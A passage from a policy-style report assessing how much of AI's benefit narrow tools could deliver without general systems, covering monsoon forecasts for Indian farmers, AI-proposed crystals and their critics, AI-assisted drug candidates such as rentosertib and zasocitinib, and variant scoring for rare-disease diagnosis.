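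India has since built on the project. In May 2026 the meteorological department launched its own system, which combines AI with physics-based models and issues forecasts every Wednesday for up to four weeks ahead. It covers 3,196 blocks (subdivisions of districts) in parts of 15 states and one union territory, according to Informist's *IMD to issue granular forecast of southwest monsoon advancement in 15 states*. The government puts the margin of error at about four days.

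The Straits Times' *India monsoon starts almost 40% short as El Nino curbs rain* (2026) reported that rainfall across India was nearly 40 per cent below normal by 17 June. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Monsoon* (2026), the rain reached Kerala about five days after the four-day margin in the department's older forecast had passed. That miss doesn't count against the block-level system, which makes a different prediction, but farmers may not distinguish between the two.

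### What farmers did with a forecast

Michael Kremer, a Nobel laureate in economics who helps lead the Chicago team, thinks such forecasts probably earn farmers more than $100 for every dollar the government spends. The messages cost very little to send, so even a small average gain would give a high return. But the estimate comes from someone involved in the project, and it depends on farmers changing what they do.

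A randomised trial in the state of Telangana gives the best evidence that they might. J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* describes how researchers divided 250 villages into three groups in 2022. Farmers in 100 villages received a monsoon forecast about 40 days ahead, farmers in 50 were offered insurance, and farmers in the other 100 received nothing. The forecast came from the Potsdam Institute in Germany, not from the AI blend of 2025. It had been right about 73 per cent of the time in tests on the previous fifty years, and it was right again in the year of the trial.

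The forecast was for an average season. This was bad news for farmers who had expected early rain, and they planted 22 per cent less land. It was good news for those who had expected late rain, who planted 21 per cent more and were 36 per cent more likely to grow a cash crop. Farmers whose expectations matched the forecast changed nothing.

Their gains are harder to measure because severe floods hit the area that year. When the researchers left out flooded farms, farmers who received good news made about $493 more profit than similar farmers without the forecast, and those who received bad news made about $341 less. Both figures are imprecise. Some of the farmers with bad news seem to have put their effort into businesses off the farm instead, which may explain their lower profit. Across everyone who received the forecast, food consumption was 7 per cent higher than in the villages that received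 nothing, where people consumed about $13 of food each over 30 days. The difference is a little under $1 per person a month, which is small but a real gain for households that consume so little.

Forecasts sent by text message may not have as much effect. In Telangana, researchers delivered the forecast in person by visiting households. A review by the Innovation Commission (2025) includes a trial in Maharashtra in which farmers who received weather and market information by text did not change their behaviour. The 2025 programme may have reached 38 million phones but influenced far fewer decisions.

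A forecast also isn't enough to determine what a particular farmer should plant. Aitken and colleagues sent probabilities because the right response depends on savings, seeds and irrigation, and on whether anyone in the family has another job. A general assistant could ask about these things and talk through the options. A rule allowing only narrow tools would forbid that extra help, but the farmers in Telangana benefited from the forecasts without it.

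### How a program proposes a crystal

Batteries, solar panels and computer chips depend on crystals, which are solids whose atoms are arranged in a repeating pattern. There are far too many possible combinations of elements and patterns to test them all in a laboratory, so chemists want to predict which would be stable.

A crystal is stable if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging into other compounds. Suppose two elements, A and B, each have an energy of zero, and the known compound AB has an energy of −1 per atom. The four atoms in a proposed crystal, A₃B, could instead form one unit of AB with two atoms of A left over, and that mixture has an average energy of −0.5 per atom. A₃B should therefore be stable if its energy is −0.6 per atom, but it would tend to break up if its energy is −0.4. Researchers call the set of lowest-energy compounds the convex hull, and a new crystal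 has to lie on or below it to count as stable.

Chemists can calculate these energies with density functional theory, a method from quantum mechanics, but it is slow for millions of candidates. GNoME, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2023, uses a neural network to reduce the number of calculations. Another program creates candidates, for example by swapping elements in known crystals. The network quickly estimates their energies and filters out the unpromising ones. Density functional theory then checks the rest, and its results become training data for the next round.

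GNoME produced 2.2 million crystals that looked stable compared with those in earlier databases. Many competed with one another, as A₃B competes with AB, and 381,000 remained on the final hull, the set of crystals predicted not to decompose into others. The list included 52,000 layered compounds resembling graphene and 528 possible lithium conductors for batteries. DeepMind reported that other laboratories had already made 736 of the structures independently.

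Microsoft researchers described MatterGen in *Nature* in January 2025. The model proposes materials designed to have a property the user specifies. It begins with a random arrangement of atoms and corrects it step by step into a crystal, much as image generators turn noise into a picture. Its developers trained it on about 608,000 stable structures, and its proposals were more than twice as likely to be both new and stable as those of earlier generators. They tested it by requesting a material with a resistance to compression of 200 gigapascals. A laboratory in Shenzhen made one of the proposed materials, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, and measured its resistance at 169 gigapascals.

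### New crystals or old ones

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), two chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined a random sample of GNoME's proposals. They found none that were credible, new and useful all at once, 404 Media reported. They also objected to calling these compounds "materials", a word they would keep for things with some demonstrated use.

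Their strongest objection, which The Stack quotes, concerns how GNoME arranges metals. When a crystal containing two similar metals is made in a furnace, the metal atoms usually scatter at random over the same positions. A program can instead place them in alternating rows and count the result as a new crystal, then choose a different pattern of rows and count another. A chemist who tries to make either one may get a disordered compound that textbooks already describe.

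DeepMind told reporters it stood by all the claims in its paper, according to Silicon Republic. By 2025, some critics wanted the journal to retract the study because they thought many of the crystals were duplicates. Nature reported similar complaints about lists from Microsoft and Meta.

The same problem appeared when robots began making the crystals. A-Lab, a robotic system at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, chose recipes with software trained on published papers, mixed and heated powders, and used X-rays to identify the products. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in 2023 that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data the following year and concluded that A-Lab had discovered nothing new. They thought about two-thirds of the successes were probably disordered versions of known compounds, which the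 software had misidentified as new, ordered ones. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, replied that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a person could analyse the samples better.

MatterGen's test compound had disordered metals too. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued in 2025 that it was really a compound first described in 1972 and already included in the training data.

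The critics seem to be mostly right about novelty, but the tools can still be useful, because a battery company can benefit from a known compound that nobody has tried in a battery. In a project that Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory announced in January 2024, AI and physics-based calculations cut 32 million candidates for a solid battery electrolyte to 18. The laboratory made and tested one that could replace up to 70 per cent of the lithium with sodium, which is cheaper and far more abundant. The project took less than nine months. It is probably a better model for the field than a list of 381,000 crystals, because the researchers looked for a material for a specific use and then tested what they found.

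### The road to a product

New materials commonly take ten to twenty years to get from the laboratory to the market. The table sets out the main steps.

| Step | What narrow tools can do | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a crystal and check its stability | Most of the work | Spotting disorder and duplicates |
| Make a sample | Suggest recipes and run robots | Failed reactions and impurities |
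| Identify and measure it | Read X-ray patterns, with some errors | Checks by an expert |
| Test it in a device | Estimate lifetime from early results | Repeated use, heat and ageing |
| Manufacture it | Tune a process that already runs | Finding a cheap process, building the plant |
| Win over customers and regulators | Little | Safety tests, standards and contracts |

The tools help most in the early steps, when candidates are proposed and checked. If those steps took two years out of fifteen, a perfect tool for them would still leave thirteen years of work. Narrow tools can also shorten some later steps. In 2019, Severson, Attia and colleagues showed that a program could use data from a lithium battery's first 100 charging cycles to predict how many cycles it would last, with an average error of about 9 per cent. Some of the batteries lasted more than 2,000 cycles, so such predictions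 could save months of testing. But a manufacturer will still want to test some batteries until they fail before using that type in a car.

Proposed materials are also harder to score than weather forecasts. Observations of the atmosphere show within hours how accurate an AIFS forecast was. GNoME's score comes from a calculation that does not cover whether the metals will mix, whether anyone can make the compound cheaply or whether it has any use. Developers can train a narrow tool to predict the calculated energy very well and still be a long way from a useful material.

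In 2024 a study by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), appeared to show that the tools sped up the whole process. It reported large gains among materials researchers at an American company, extending to patents and new products, and journalists and economists cited it widely. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings and asked for the paper to be withdrawn, so its figures can't support either side of the argument.

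### Agents that plan experiments

General systems could be most useful in the middle of that table, where researchers read old papers, choose a recipe, notice that something has gone wrong and decide what to try next. Cheetham and Seshadri complained mainly that GNoME needed more expertise in making and identifying crystals. A general system trained on the chemical literature could supply some of that expertise, and might, for example, recognise a disordered compound from 1972 before anyone tried to make it.

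In September 2025, MIT researchers described CRESt, a system that plans experiments using scientific papers, past results and images, and has robots carry them out. Over three months, it explored more than 900 mixtures and ran 3,500 tests to find a better catalyst for a type of fuel cell. The best catalyst combined eight elements and delivered 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. General models that work with text and images helped to narrow the search and spot mistakes, such as a misplaced sample. However, a narrow statistical method chose among the remaining mixtures, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the general models.

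Google DeepMind evidently expects general models to matter in this work. In December 2025 it announced plans to open an automated materials laboratory in Britain in 2026, with its general model Gemini built in from the start and robots making and measuring hundreds of materials a day. If it works, the laboratory would speed up the middle steps considerably. It would do much less for ageing tests, and factories would take just as long to build.

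### Farmers now, energy users later

Weather forecasting gets the grade "preserved" because narrow tools already deliver it. The people who benefit include some of the poorest discussed in the debate over AI. Indian farmers can use a better forecast this season if it arrives before the rain and they have the land, seed or savings to act on it. Coastal towns get better warning of where a cyclone will land. People in places with few weather stations gain less. Rasp and colleagues found large errors in areas such as the Andes and the Himalayas, and had to fill gaps in their training data with estimates.

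The benefit of new materials is only "partly preserved" with narrow tools. These tools can propose candidates and help test them, but general agents might save a few years between the proposal and a working device. Without them, manufacturers and their investors would feel the delay first, since they own the laboratories and patents. Households would feel it much later, when new batteries or solar panels reached them in, say, 2045 instead of 2040. The delay would probably matter most to people who still have no reliable electricity. A capability cap set above today's general models would avoid some of the delay, because laboratories could keep using those models to read papers and plan experiments.

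## Designing drug molecules

A new drug, like a new battery material, begins as a proposal on a computer, and most of the work comes afterwards. But there is much better evidence of what happens to the proposals for drugs, because drug companies have used narrow tools long enough for several of the resulting drugs to reach the last stage of testing in patients. *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that advises drug companies on AI, gives an estimate that bringing one drug to market takes 10 to 15 years and costs $2 billion to $3 billion. Much of that money is spent on drugs that fail.

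### From target to pharmacy

Researchers start with a target, usually a protein they think helps cause a disease. They look for a molecule that will attach to the protein and change what it does, most often by blocking it. Chemists alter this molecule repeatedly, because a drug also has to reach the right part of the body and stay there long enough, without affecting other proteins. They test the best versions in cells and then in animals.

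If the results suggest the drug is safe enough, trials in people begin. In phase 1, a few dozen volunteers take the drug so that doctors can find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, up to a few hundred patients take it, and doctors look for signs that it works. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, often for a year or more. The company then sends all the data to a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether to allow sales.

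Narrow tools are used mostly before a drug is tested in people. They rank possible targets, predict the shapes of proteins, propose molecules and estimate which ones will be toxic. The review *From Lab to Clinic* covers 173 studies of AI in drug development, of which 68 dealt with this preclinical stage and another 19 with the step between it and phase 1. Software can also help choose doses and patients for a trial, but a trial that has to measure how patients are doing after a year still takes at least a year.

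### Predicting shapes and proposing molecules

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and a drug usually has to fit into a pocket on it. Measuring one protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold, a neural network, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids, partly by comparing the chain with similar ones from other species. If two distant positions in the chain tend to change together as the protein evolves, they probably touch when it folds. The network learned from well over 100,000 measured structures how to turn such clues into a position for each atom, and it estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is. A later version, AlphaFold 3, can predict how a small drug molecule sits in the pocket.

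A molecule generator proposes molecules that might bind to a drug target. It has learned from known compounds which arrangements of atoms are chemically plausible. Other programs score each molecule on how tightly it should bind, how toxic it might be and how hard it would be to make, and the generator then produces more molecules like the high scorers. After many rounds, chemists make and test a few of the best. RFdiffusion, from the University of Washington, does similar work for protein drugs. It starts with random positions and adjusts them step by step to form a protein backbone that fits the target. A second program then picks the amino acids.

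Neither kind of tool can show whether blocking the target will make patients better. This may be why Isomorphic Labs has been slow to produce a drug. Google DeepMind's parent company set it up in 2021 to turn AlphaFold, the best-known structure predictor, into medicines, and it raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. By the middle of that year it had not given a drug to any patient, IntuitionLabs reports, although Demis Hassabis, who runs it, had once expected trials by the end of 2025.

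### Rentosertib

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs, and half of patients die within about three to five years of diagnosis. Existing drugs slow the scarring but don't stop it. American Pharmaceutical Review's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* describes how Insilico Medicine, a Hong Kong-listed company, used two narrow tools to find a possible new treatment, rentosertib. PandaOmics, which ranks possible targets from biological data, pointed to TNIK, an enzyme involved in forming scar tissue. Chemistry42, a molecule generator, then designed a compound to block it. Insilico says the two steps took less than 18 months in total. Phase 1 began in early 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

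*Nature Medicine* published the results of the phase 2a trial in 2025. Doctors at 22 sites in China randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or to one of three doses: 30 milligrams once a day, 30 twice a day or 60 once a day. The trial lasted 12 weeks and mainly tested safety, but the doctors also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. People with this disease rarely regain lung capacity, but forced vital capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on 60 milligrams once a day, while it fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in those on the placebo.

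The rise is also uncertain, because each group had only about 18 people. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres, so the true effect could be very small. Seven patients stopped treatment because of liver problems, although four of them were also taking nintedanib, an approved drug for the disease. Only 67 per cent of the group with the largest rise finished the course, compared with 88 per cent of the placebo group. If rentosertib works but a third of patients can't stay on it for 12 weeks, it will help fewer people than the average suggests.

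A larger trial should show whether the drug works. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reports that Insilico announced its phase 3 programme on 7 July 2026, and that its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that a drug that beat existing care and changed the course of the disease would be the first of its kind. The company plans to enrol about 320 patients and treat them for 52 weeks. The trial registry gave 30 August as the expected start, so results are unlikely before 2028. Insilico found the drug in a year and a half using two narrow tools, but testing it in people will have taken about six years.

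### Zasocitinib, and what counts as an AI drug

Zasocitinib, another drug developed with a lot of help from computers, is much closer to reaching patients. It is a daily pill for plaque psoriasis, which causes raised, scaly patches of skin. It blocks TYK2, an enzyme that passes on inflammatory signals. The Japanese company Takeda bought it from Nimbus Therapeutics, an American biotech, for $4 billion upfront.

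AJMC (2025) reported that in the first phase 3 trials, more than half of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, and about 30 per cent had completely clear skin. Takeda then tested it against Sotyktu, a pill from Bristol Myers Squibb that blocks the same enzyme, TYK2. Linda Stein Gold (2026), the trial's principal investigator, reports in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* that skin cleared completely in 36.5 per cent of patients on zasocitinib and 13.9 per cent of those on Sotyktu. She thinks zasocitinib does better because it is more selective for TYK2 and because of how long it blocks one of the inflammatory signals.

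In that trial patients tolerated the two pills about equally well, but in earlier results the rate of serious adverse events over 16 weeks was 3.0 per cent with zasocitinib, 1.5 per cent with an older pill and under 1 per cent with a placebo, according to Medical Dialogues' *Zasocitinib Shows Strong Efficacy in Plaque Psoriasis in Phase 3 trials*. The FDA is giving the drug a priority review and should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

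If the FDA approves zasocitinib, people will argue about whether it is the first AI drug. Nimbus designed it with Schrödinger, a software company whose main product uses the laws of physics to calculate how tightly a molecule will bind. Machine learning helped, but the physics calculations arguably contributed more. Lists of AI drugs treat such cases inconsistently. IntuitionLabs leaves zasocitinib out of its table of candidates but includes a lymphoma drug from Schrödinger itself, whose platform it describes as physics-based.

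A narrow-only rule would allow Schrödinger's software under either label, because the software does only chemistry, though the label matters to investors and to anyone announcing a milestone. Distinguishing between the target and the molecule is more useful. Sotyktu had already shown that blocking TYK2 helps people with psoriasis, so Nimbus and Schrödinger needed only a better molecule. Likewise, an approved asthma drug already acts on the protein targeted by GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma that Generate:Biomedicines engineered with AI and took into phase 3 in December 2025. Rentosertib is riskier, since no approved drug for lung fibrosis works by blocking TNIK.

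### Safe drugs that did not work

Several earlier gambles of this kind failed. Verge Genomics, an American company, used its AI platform to search for a way to treat ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and produced a drug called VRG50635. In an early trial, doctors expected blood levels of a protein that leaks from damaged nerves to fall, but they rose. The drug never got past that trial, and *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) lists it among the field's high-profile setbacks. Verge has since turned from developing its own drugs to working with partners.

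BenevolentAI, a British company, had a similar disappointment with an eczema treatment applied to the skin. It chose the drug's target using a "knowledge graph", a large map of links between genes, diseases and drugs. In a 28-day trial with 91 adults, the treatment was safe but did not reduce itching or inflammation. The company then announced that it would cut up to 180 jobs.

BenevolentAI seems to have made a drug that people could tolerate but that acted on the wrong target, and Verge may have done the same. Developers cannot detect that mistake from a score for binding or toxicity. They would need to train a tool on many examples of targets that did and did not matter in patients, and each example requires a clinical trial.

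Some failures have other causes. Schrödinger stopped developing one of its own cancer drugs in August 2025 after linking two deaths in a phase 1 trial to the treatment. Many people call DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials. Its exploratory research took less than 12 months instead of the usual four and a half years, but its Japanese developer abandoned it two years after the first trial began.

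Counting successes and failures across the field is difficult because companies use "AI-discovered" loosely. IntuitionLabs reports that *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, an analysis by Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues for the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), identified 117 candidates from 63 companies that had entered human trials by December 2025. Of these, 60 had completed phase 1 and eight had completed phase 2. Many of the others had not yet had time to get that far, so eight in 117 is not a success rate. Still, the evidence on whether these drugs work in patients comes from very few candidates.

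### What better molecules are worth

The best-known estimate of success rates comes from Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, which found that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered molecules passed phase 1, well above the historical average. In phase 2 the success rate was about 40 per cent, close to the average for all drugs.

How much this helps depends on how often ordinary drugs pass each phase. The FDA's rough guide is that 70 per cent of drugs pass phase 1, 33 per cent pass phase 2 and 25 to 30 per cent pass phase 3. If the phase 3 rate is 27.5 per cent, then of 1,000 drugs entering trials, 700 pass phase 1, 231 pass phase 2 and about 64 pass phase 3, an overall success rate of 6.4 per cent. If 85 per cent pass phase 1 instead and the later rates stay the same, about 77 succeed. The 150 additional drugs that enter phase 2 yield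 only about 13 more successes, because most of them fail in phase 2 or 3 for the same reasons as ordinary drugs.

But the FDA's figure for phase 3 looks too low. BIO, the American biotechnology trade association, tracked trials from 2011 to 2020 and found that 52 per cent of drugs passed phase 1, 28.9 per cent passed phase 2 and 57.8 per cent passed phase 3. Regulators then approved 90.6 per cent of applications. The overall rate is similar, at 7.9 per cent, but meeting the same targets for phases 1 and 2 would bring a much larger gain.

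| Assumption | Overall success with the FDA's rates | Overall success with BIO's rates |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 6.4% | 7.9% |
| 85% pass phase 1 | 7.7% | 12.9% |
| 50% pass phase 2 | 9.6% | 13.6% |
| 85% pass phase 1 and 50% pass phase 2 | 11.7% | 22.3% |

Safer molecules alone would raise the number of successful drugs by more than 60 per cent with BIO's rates, but by about a fifth with the FDA's. The 85 per cent figure is also shaky. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* lists several weaknesses in the analysis behind it, including the small number of drugs and a reliance on companies' own disclosures. A start-up with impatient investors may also be quicker than a large company to call phase 1 a success and move to the next phase.

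Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, is more hopeful. He thinks better safety predictions could double the overall success rate from 8 to 16 per cent, and that new AI models could cut development from twelve years to seven or eight, The Decoder reports. Doubling the success rate through better safety predictions would be difficult. Even if every drug passed phase 1, BIO's success rates for the later stages would give an overall rate of only about 15 per cent, though better predictions would also prevent some later failures.

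The time savings are easier to believe, and narrow tools could deliver much of them. Insilico says it typically needs 13 months to find a candidate ready for development, compared with about four and a half years by traditional methods. That would save nearly three and a half years, most of what Narasimhan hopes for. But Insilico and Narasimhan both have a commercial interest in these claims, and no independent study has confirmed figures like these across companies.

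### A general model as a protein designer

Rentosertib and zasocitinib were in human trials before ChatGPT came out, so neither needed a general system of the current kind. Timing partly explains this, since a drug that a general model helped to find in 2025 could hardly have reached phase 3 by now. Recent laboratory work gives a better idea of what general models might add.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, describes an attempt to use a general model in place of RFdiffusion. The researchers gave GPT-6.2 the structures of five target proteins and asked for small proteins that would bind to them. The model reasoned about which surfaces might fit together and wrote code to calculate suitable shapes. Specialist models then supplied the amino acids and chose which candidates to test. The protein company Onava made 322 of the designs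 in its laboratory, and 35 of them, or 10.9 per cent, bound to their targets.

RFdiffusion's developers reported a 19 per cent success rate in their original 2023 paper, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 pointed out in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). The comparison is loose because the two groups did not use all the same targets, and success rates vary greatly by target. Of GPT-6.2's 35 successes, 18 were for one target and only one was for another, according to oaoage's Japanese report *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026). Specialist tools have also improved since 2023. BindCraft's developers reported success rates of between 10 and 100 per cent, depending on the target, in *Nature* in 2025.

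GPT-6 did better at altering proteins that already worked. It wrote new sequences for the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibodies), and 128 of the 182 versions bound. OpenAI's models have overtaken some specialist tools on computer benchmarks.

| Task | OpenAI's general models | Specialist tool |
|---|---|---|
| Small proteins that bound their target in the laboratory | 10.9% | 19% (RFdiffusion) |
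| Designing a protein around a fixed fragment | 43.7% | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a requested overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Placing a small molecule in its pocket | 93% | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

Only the first row reports laboratory results. The 43.7 per cent is the score of a model that OpenAI has not released, and GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the same test. OpenAI acknowledges that its models may have memorised some of the benchmark answers, which could explain part of the large lead in the last row. The models are also weak at predicting a whole protein's structure from its sequence, which is what AlphaFold does.

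Forbidding general systems today would therefore do little harm at the design step itself. It could do more harm in a few years if the unreleased model's lead carries over to the laboratory, but specialist tools will presumably keep improving too, and OpenAI's experiment still relied on them.

### Running the tools

General systems seem more useful for the work researchers do between using one specialist tool and the next. In *Introducing LifeSciBench* (June 2026), which presented a set of biology test questions, OpenAI explained that real research rarely looks like a clean prediction problem. Researchers have to make sense of conflicting results, find out why an experiment failed and decide what to try next.

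The Chan–Lam coupling is a reaction that joins a nitrogen atom to a ring of carbon atoms, a link found in many drugs, but it often produces little of the desired compound. OpenAI reported in *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) that its GPT-5.4 model, working with Molecule.one's Maria system, found an unexpected additive that improved the yield for more than 80 per cent of the starting materials tested. A narrow tool could have ranked a list of additives, but someone would first have had to include this one.

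Anthropic's Claude Science runs the specialist tools itself. A researcher can ask it in one sentence to screen for a promising compound, and it carries out the analysis and returns the results, according to MedCity News (2026). Drug companies are adopting such systems quickly. Bristol Myers Squibb agreed in May 2026 to provide Claude to more than 30,000 employees, and OpenAI has agreements with Novo Nordisk, Eli Lilly, Moderna and Sanofi, Pharmaceutical Technology reports.

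Under a narrow-only rule, scientists could keep using AlphaFold, RFdiffusion, PandaOmics and Chemistry42, but they would have to run and connect the tools by hand, as they did when Insilico found rentosertib. A large company such as Bristol Myers Squibb can pay computational chemists to do that. A four-person university laboratory studying an obscure disease may not be able to, and would probably lose more from the rule.

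The rule would also cut off one source of new narrow tools. OpenAI built GPT-4b micro, a model for engineering proteins, by taking a smaller version of its general model GPT-4o and training it further on protein sequences, biological text and structures (LLMBase, 2025). The finished model could perhaps remain in use as a narrow tool, but nobody could build its successor the same way.

The largest possible loss is in choosing targets. If general systems could weigh the evidence from genetics, animal studies and old trials well enough to raise the phase 2 success rate to 50 per cent, they would add more successful drugs than the phase 1 improvement that people already credit to AI. Nobody has yet shown in patients that they can. BenevolentAI also hoped to find good targets by combining a huge amount of existing knowledge, and its eczema treatment failed. That failure is weak evidence against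 today's general systems, because they can reason about evidence in ways that BenevolentAI's map of links, from several years ago, could not.

### Patients, prices and patents

The grade for drug design is "partly preserved". Narrow tools can already find targets and design molecules, and they probably save years before the first trial. General systems would add something between those steps, and perhaps much more if they became better at picking targets. A capability cap set above today's models would keep the help general systems give with running the tools, but lose whatever more capable systems might contribute later.

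Patients waiting for treatments in the late 2030s and after would lose out, though they could not know which drug they had missed. Drugs now in phase 3 would not be lost.

Most of the benefits that narrow tools preserve go to people with common or profitable diseases. *Takeda's zasocitinib shows high rates of skin clearance in phase 3* (Everson, 2026) puts the number of people with psoriasis at about 64 million, and some analysts think zasocitinib could eventually earn $5 billion a year if regulators approve it for other conditions too. *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery and Development* notes that investment in AI drug discovery is concentrated in cancer and neurology, mostly in rich countries. A tool that halves the cost of finding a molecule gives companies reason to work on more diseases, but not on those that mainly affect people too poor to pay for treatment.

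Cheaper discovery does not guarantee a cheaper drug. Bristol Myers Squibb launched Sotyktu in the United States in 2022 at a list price of about $75,000 a year. A patent normally lasts 20 years from filing, and during that time the owner can keep cheaper copies off the market. Takeda's zasocitinib may bring the price down by competing with Sotyktu, or Takeda may charge more because its pill works better. Patients without good insurance or a public health service might have to wait until the patents expire, whichever kind of AI helped to find the drug.

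The Decoder reports that Anthropic says it will work on treatments for neglected diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable, focusing on the stages before human trials. It wants to help patients with these diseases and to use the experience to improve its general models. A rule allowing only narrow AI would remove those models and, with them, the second reason for funding the work. Someone would still have to pay for the trials with or without the rule.

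## Diagnosing and treating rare diseases

The European Union calls a disease rare if it affects no more than one person in 2,000. Because there are thousands of these diseases, they affect many people in total. *Assessing rare diseases prevalence using literature quantification* puts the total at 3.5 to 5.9 per cent of the world's population, or 263 to 446 million people. In *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases*, Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues (2019) counted 6,172 rare diseases in Orphanet, a European database. About 72 per cent of them are genetic, and 70 per cent begin only in childhood.

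Most doctors will never have seen a given rare disease, so patients go from one specialist to the next. They wait more than five years on average for a correct diagnosis, according to *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Even after a diagnosis, they often get no treatment. Patient groups commonly say that only about 5 per cent of rare diseases have an approved drug. The share of patients whose disease has an approved drug is presumably higher, since companies tend to start with the less rare diseases.

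Patients are spread very unevenly across rare diseases. Nguengang Wakap and colleagues found that 149 diseases account for about 80 per cent of rare disease cases, while around 85 per cent of the diseases they analysed each affect fewer than one person in a million. *The estimated burden of rare diseases in South Africa using Orphanet* estimates that about 3 million South Africans have a rare disease and that fewer than 12,000 of them have one of the 3,135 rarest.

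### A fixed cost with few people to share it

Suppose a company spends $5 million on a tool that diagnoses one disease. The money pays for collecting and labelling data, training and testing the network, and getting regulatory approval, and the total hardly changes with the number of people who use the tool. If a screening programme uses it on 2 million people, it costs $2.50 each. If it serves only the 2,000 people who have a rare disease, it costs $2,500 each. A health service might well pay that to end a five-year search for a diagnosis, but with 50 patients the tool would cost $100,000 each, and nobody will build it.

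A general system costs far more to build than a specialist tool, but its developer can spread the cost over every use, including homework and contracts. If one cost $5 billion and answered a trillion questions, the cost of building it would come to half a cent per answer, whether the question was about a cold or a disease with 50 patients. Somebody would still have to check the answers about the rare disease.

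A lack of data may be an even harder limit than a lack of money. ScreenPoint trained and tested its mammography program on more than 10,000 cancers. A disease that affects one person in a million has about 8,000 living patients worldwide, and their records are spread across hundreds of hospitals in dozens of languages.

This argument has two weaknesses. First, the 149 most common rare diseases have many patients. If 300 million people have a rare disease and 80 per cent of them have one of these, the average is about 1.6 million patients per disease, and a $5 million tool would cost roughly $3 per patient. Second, the argument assumes that every disease needs its own tool. A $5 million tool that covered 3,000 diseases with 300 patients each would serve 900,000 people, at less than $6 each. It would still be narrow if it did only one kind of task, and developers have already built several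 such tools.

### Scoring mutations across the whole genome

One such task is reading a patient's genes. A missense variant is a change in DNA that swaps one amino acid in a protein for another. Everybody has thousands of these, most of them harmless, and a geneticist has to work out which one, if any, is making the patient ill. ClinVar, a public database, has clinical classifications for more than 80,000 missense variants, but tens of millions are possible.

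Google DeepMind's AlphaMissense rates 57 per cent of all possible missense variants as likely harmless and 32 per cent as likely harmful, and leaves the rest undecided. It builds on AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. *AlphaMissenseR*, a paper on software for exploring AlphaMissense's predictions, describes how DeepMind adjusted the program using data on how common each variant is. A variant that many people carry is probably harmless, because a mutation that killed children would rarely spread. The program doesn't need data from patients with a particular disease, so it avoids the shortage of such data for rare diseases.

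*AlphaMissense is better correlated with functional assays of missense impact* (Ljungdahl, Kohani and colleagues, 2023) compared AlphaMissense and 38 other predictors against laboratory experiments that measure what each mutation does to a protein. AlphaMissense agreed with the experiments better than earlier programs did. But it can do badly on the one gene that matters to a patient. *Genetic variant classification by predicted protein structure* reports zebrafish tests of variants in IRF6, a gene linked to cleft lip and palate. Of 18 variants that turned out to be harmless, AlphaMissense had called 15 harmful. For congenital myasthenic syndromes, which are inherited diseases that weaken the muscles, *Assessing the Utility of ColabFold and AlphaMissense in Determining Missense Variant Pathogenicity* found that AlphaMissense recognised 31 of 42 harmful variants but only 8 of 19 harmless ones.

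The review *Making sense of missense* suggests that such errors arise partly because AlphaMissense treats damage to a protein as equivalent to disease. People can be healthy even when some of their proteins are damaged. In the gene CPA1, for instance, the variants that cause inflammation of the pancreas give the protein a harmful new effect, while those that only stop it working, which AlphaMissense often flagged, are usually harmless.

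popEVE, from Harvard Medical School and the Centre for Genomic Regulation in Barcelona, tackles part of this problem. Orenbuch, Shearer and colleagues (2025), in *Proteome-wide model for human disease genetics*, describe two stages. First, two existing programs compare versions of a protein from many species. If a certain position has kept the same amino acid through hundreds of millions of years of evolution, a change there is probably damaging. This ranks the mutations within one protein fairly well, but it doesn't allow a comparison between proteins, and a broken protein may kill a child in one case and cause mild trouble in old age in another.

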